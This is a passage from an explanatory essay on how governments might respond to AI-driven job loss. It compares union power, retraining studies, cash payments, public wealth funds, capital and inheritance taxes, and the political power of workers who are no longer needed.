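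The argument depends on employers having power over pay. Suppose a worker produces $28 of value an hour for her firm but earns $22, because changing jobs would mean a longer commute and new childcare. A union or a higher minimum wage could raise her pay to $25, and the firm would still profit from employing her. If employers competed fiercely for workers, she would already earn $28, and her pay would fall only if demand for her work fell or more people offered to do it.

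In a 2024 report, the Economic Policy Institute points out that fast technological progress has not usually come with high unemployment. Productivity grew by 4.1 percent a year between 1948 and 1953, when unemployment averaged 4.2 percent, but by less than 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, when unemployment averaged 6.4 percent. Employment has also changed differently in countries with the same computers. Among Americans who finished high school but not college, the employment rate fell from 77 to 71 percent between 2000 and 2022, while the German rate rose from 70 to 83 percent.

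Acemoglu and Restrepo give technology much more weight. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), they compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and sex. Relative wages fell most in groups that had specialised in routine work in fast-automating industries, and those declines account for 50 to 70 percent of the overall change in relative wages between 1980 and 2016. The decline of unions explained little of the change.

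That method compares groups, so it would miss a loss of bargaining power that held down everyone's pay equally. It is good evidence about which workers fell behind, but weaker evidence about why typical pay lagged behind productivity. The German figures suggest that policy can limit the damage even where technology causes it.

Even if Bivens and Zipperer are right about the past, unions and minimum wages can only help people employers need. If AI could do the $28-an-hour worker's job for $10 an hour, a union could not win her much more than $10 unless it stopped the firm from using AI. For that case, Bivens and Zipperer write, "Ownership has to be redistributed."

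### Retraining

Economists, AI experts and the public often name retraining as a remedy for job losses from AI, according to Workshift, a news site about education and work. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied the main American training programme, which pays for courses in subjects such as nursing and data analysis. The study matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only help with job searching.

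Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter, in 2010 prices, than the workers they were matched with for comparison. That was a gain of about 15 percent on the roughly $10,000 a quarter they had earned before training. Those who trained for another highly exposed job gained 29 percent less than those who trained for more general work.

The study includes only people who had earnings in each of the three quarters after training, so it leaves out the programme's failures. It also tracks earnings for only those nine months, and caseworkers may have chosen trainees who would have done well anyway. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?*, Karen Ni, one of the researchers, warns against generalising from these mostly low-paid workers to everyone.

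Using data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain from training for exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations. But employers were short of workers in much of that period, and they had found in the first version of the study that workers gained most from training when labour was scarce. Training could therefore help less during a wave of AI layoffs, when more people would need it.

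*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion about the same programme. The paper found that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation, and that some of the rise in participants' pay may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. But the studies cover different people. Jacobs and Canedy used 23 million records from 2017 to 2023, while the programme paid for only about 1.67 million training spells between 2012 and 2023. Most of their records must therefore belong to people who received other help, such as job-search advice.

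Some training has worked well in randomised trials. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports that programmes for particular industries raised low-wage workers' earnings by 12 to 34 percent. These programmes screened applicants, so the results may not apply to everyone who loses a job. Leung and Pei (2023) estimate that unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in college or other postsecondary courses earned 6 percent more three to four years later. That would make up for only part of what displaced workers usually lose in the long term.

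Retraining can also help the people who switch jobs without narrowing the pay gap between the two jobs. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, show this with a model in which some workers, such as engineers, build AI, while others, such as customer service agents, compete with it. If more agents become engineers, engineering gets cheaper, and so does AI. The remaining agents cannot earn more than the AI that could replace them, so their pay does not catch up. While AI is taking over their work, the pay ratio depends only on the technology:

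engineers' wage ÷ agents' wage = (A × Φ)^(1/α)

In a simple version of the model, suppose there are equal numbers of engineers and agents, all earning $60,000, and engineers account for half the cost of building AI. A 50 percent rise in AI's productivity then raises engineers' pay to $90,000 and cuts agents' pay to $40,000. If 10 percent of agents retrain as engineers, each of them gains $50,000 a year, but engineers still earn 2.25 times as much as agents. That ratio starts to fall only after about one in seven agents has retrained. At that point, AI has taken over all of the agents' old work, and the remaining agents help to build it.

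A tax would do more for the agents who stay behind. Taking $20,000 from each engineer would restore every agent's income to $60,000 and leave the engineers with $70,000, still more than they had before. But Jackson and Kanik assume that people work just as much however heavily the state taxes them, so redistribution would probably cost more in practice.

Under full automation, workers would have no better job to train for. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how governments respond to AI, warns in *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) that retraining and help with relocating may not restore full employment if AI can replace most labour. It says governments would then have to consider how fast to let AI spread.

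### Cash payments

The largest recent American cash trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found that the larger payments reduced the share of people in work by 2 percentage points, working time by 1.3 hours a week, and income excluding the payments by about $1,500 a year. Recipients were still much better off while the payments lasted, but they did not move into better jobs. A companion paper found that their savings and debts both rose slightly, so their net worth hardly changed.

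Three years of cash payments relieved poverty but did not give people a lasting way out of it. A permanent payment might have different effects, because people can plan around it. Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no fall in employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment may have held steady partly because people spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs.

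Regular payments can also help children. In the 1990s, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina began paying its members a share of casino profits, about $4,000 a year for each adult. Randall Akee and colleagues (2010) found that children from the poorest of these households completed about one more year of schooling by age 21. Under full automation, though, more schooling would not lead to a better job.

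Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, or roughly a tenth of national income. Today, such payments would also reduce output because some people would work less. That loss would shrink as machines took over more of the work. Raising the money would become harder, however, because governments now rely heavily on taxing wages.

A fixed payment would also fall behind in a fast-growing economy. If average income started at $60,000 and grew by 10 percent a year, a payment of $12,000 would fall from 20 percent of average income to 3 percent in 20 years.

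### Giving everyone a share of the capital

A public wealth fund avoids this problem because its income grows with the capital it owns. Norway's fund, which invests the state's oil revenue abroad, is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. The government tries to spend no more than about 3 percent of the fund a year, and uses the money for public services instead of sending people cheques.

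Few countries could build such a fund quickly. At Norway's payout rate of 3 percent a year, the United States would need $400,000 per person to pay everyone $12,000 a year. The total would be about $136 trillion, or roughly three quarters of all American household wealth in 2025. If full automation raised returns so much that a fund could safely pay out 10 percent, $41 trillion would be enough. But a government that waited for those returns would have to buy shares at much higher prices or take them from their owners.

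Legal protection for a public fund doesn't necessarily protect its payments. Alaska's constitution prevents politicians from spending the principal of the state's fund, but not from cutting the dividend it pays residents. In 2016, during a budget crisis, the governor vetoed half the money for the dividend, and residents received $1,022 each instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld his power to do so.

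Governments can also give capital directly to children. In an experiment that began in 2007, Oklahoma put $1,000 into savings accounts for randomly chosen newborns. Researchers found slightly better social and emotional development at about age four, particularly in disadvantaged families. The children reached adulthood only recently, so it is too early to know whether the accounts affect their careers or wealth. The Georgia land lottery's windfalls faded within a generation, though at that time losers could catch up by working.

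### Which policies would survive full automation

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares these proposals in a framework where production needs both physical capital and thinking, which people or AI can do. Once AI can do all of the thinking, software is plentiful and growth depends on how quickly companies can build computers and robots, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of that equipment.

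The table shows their conclusions for full automation. In every row except the first, the government pays out the revenue equally as a basic income.

| Policy | Spreads ownership of capital? | Reduces income inequality? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal capital shares for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | No | Yes |
| Sale of permits to build computers and robots | No | Yes |
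| Tax on land or energy | No | Yes, but less reliably |
| Tax on consumption | No | Yes, but less reliably |
| Tax on the use of AI software ("token tax") | No | No |

A token tax could reduce inequality early on, while AI companies earn a lot from their software, but it would raise little once most of the income went to hardware. This assumes that AI companies compete with each other. A company with the only good model could charge far more than its running costs, and taxing it might raise money for a long time.

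Growiec and colleagues favour giving people shares in capital, or a basic income that rises with capital income. People could not sell their shares, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. Their framework sorts policies and does not forecast outcomes. It assumes that AI remains under human control and does not calculate how large any policy would have to be.

### Taxing capital and inheritances

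Trammell and Patel think capital taxes would be easier to defend politically under full automation. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage work and enterprise, but machines would not need that encouragement. Voters also tend to regard inherited fortunes as less deserved than high pay.

Under full automation, these taxes would slow growth more than they do now, because growth would depend on how much income people reinvested in machines. In today's rich countries, lower saving makes people poorer without permanently changing the growth rate.

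Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year and its owners reinvest 60 percent of their income. The economy then grows by 12 percent a year and is 9.6 times as large after 20 years. If the state takes half of all capital income and gives it to people who spend it, growth falls to 6 percent a year and the economy is 3.2 times as large after 20 years. The state could avoid much of this loss by putting the money into a public fund that buys more machines, but people would then have less to spend at first.

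An inheritance tax might do less to discourage saving. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money those people had kept in case they lived longer. They suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a grant for every baby. They also think the tax rate on capital would have to rise with wealth, because richer investors may keep earning higher returns.

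The biggest obstacle is that owners of capital can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If he puts all new investment in the other country, it will have twice as much of his capital as the first after about eight years at a 5 percent return, or about seven months at a 100 percent return. Robot factories also would not need skilled local workers, so they could move to almost any low-tax country.

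Countries could discourage owners from moving capital abroad to avoid tax by agreeing on a minimum rate. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to tax large companies' profits at 15 percent or more, which shows such deals are possible. But in June 2025 the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of the system after the United States threatened to retaliate. Trammell and Patel expect agreement to become harder, because a tax haven that attracted enough robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Taxing land would avoid the problem, since nobody can move it abroad, but land and other natural resources earn too small a share of world income to pay for large transfers.

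### Whether people without work would keep political power

Governments may have less reason to help people whose labour nobody needs. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that elites in many countries extended the vote because they feared revolution. Industry had brought workers together and made them easier to organise. Trammell and Patel credit the researcher Ben Garfinkel with the worry that workers would lose this political power once AI took away their economic power. A ruler with robot soldiers would also not need the army's consent.

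Oil states are the closest thing to evidence of how governments behave when they depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. Their governments can fund themselves from oil, which employs few people. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered its oil, and it has remained one. Existing democracies might resemble Norway more than the Gulf monarchies, although Norway's government still depends on its citizens' work and taxes.

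Voters also have power now, before any of this has happened, and Leicht points out that Americans can use theirs on the leading AI companies. Pensioners show that people can keep political influence after they stop working. They cannot strike, but they vote in large numbers, and politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. But pensioners can say they paid for those pensions through decades of work, and people who had never had a job could not say the same.

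Trammell and Patel argue that power can also come from the ability to destroy. AI might enable many more people to make biological weapons, for example, so the rich might have to take the poor seriously even without needing their labour. Trammell and Patel hope to spread just enough power to give everyone a say without endangering the world. It is hard to see how a government could do this safely, and fear of the poor might lead to surveillance instead of generosity.

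Governments could also try to keep people economically important by steering AI towards tools that help workers. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson have proposed this, but AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) casts doubt on whether officials can predict which technologies will help workers. Trammell and Patel think that keeping labour essential forever is hopeless. Steering might still keep it essential for longer, which would be valuable if voters used that time to secure a share of the capital while they had the power to demand one.

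### What governments have done so far

In October 2025, the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax on companies that replace workers with robots or AI. The next month, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. By May 2026 there were many other proposals in Congress, but states and local governments had passed most of the rules on AI, according to the Economic Policy Institute. The institute's main worry about the states was that federal law would override their rules.

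AI companies have made proposals too. Jackson and Kanik note that OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income or the returns from AI. A company risks little by suggesting such taxes before a legislature has written a bill.

No country has permanently introduced a universal basic income, according to Growiec and colleagues. The Marshall Islands have come close. In November 2025, the government began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter from a trust fund financed largely by the United States.

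The United States has started giving capital to children, though not in response to AI. A law passed in July 2025 provides $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, invested in a fund of company shares. At a return of 7 percent, the grant would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and a child whose parents contributed the maximum every year would have about $173,000. Every child born in these years gets some capital, but the accounts could also widen the gap between children whose parents can save and those whose parents cannot.
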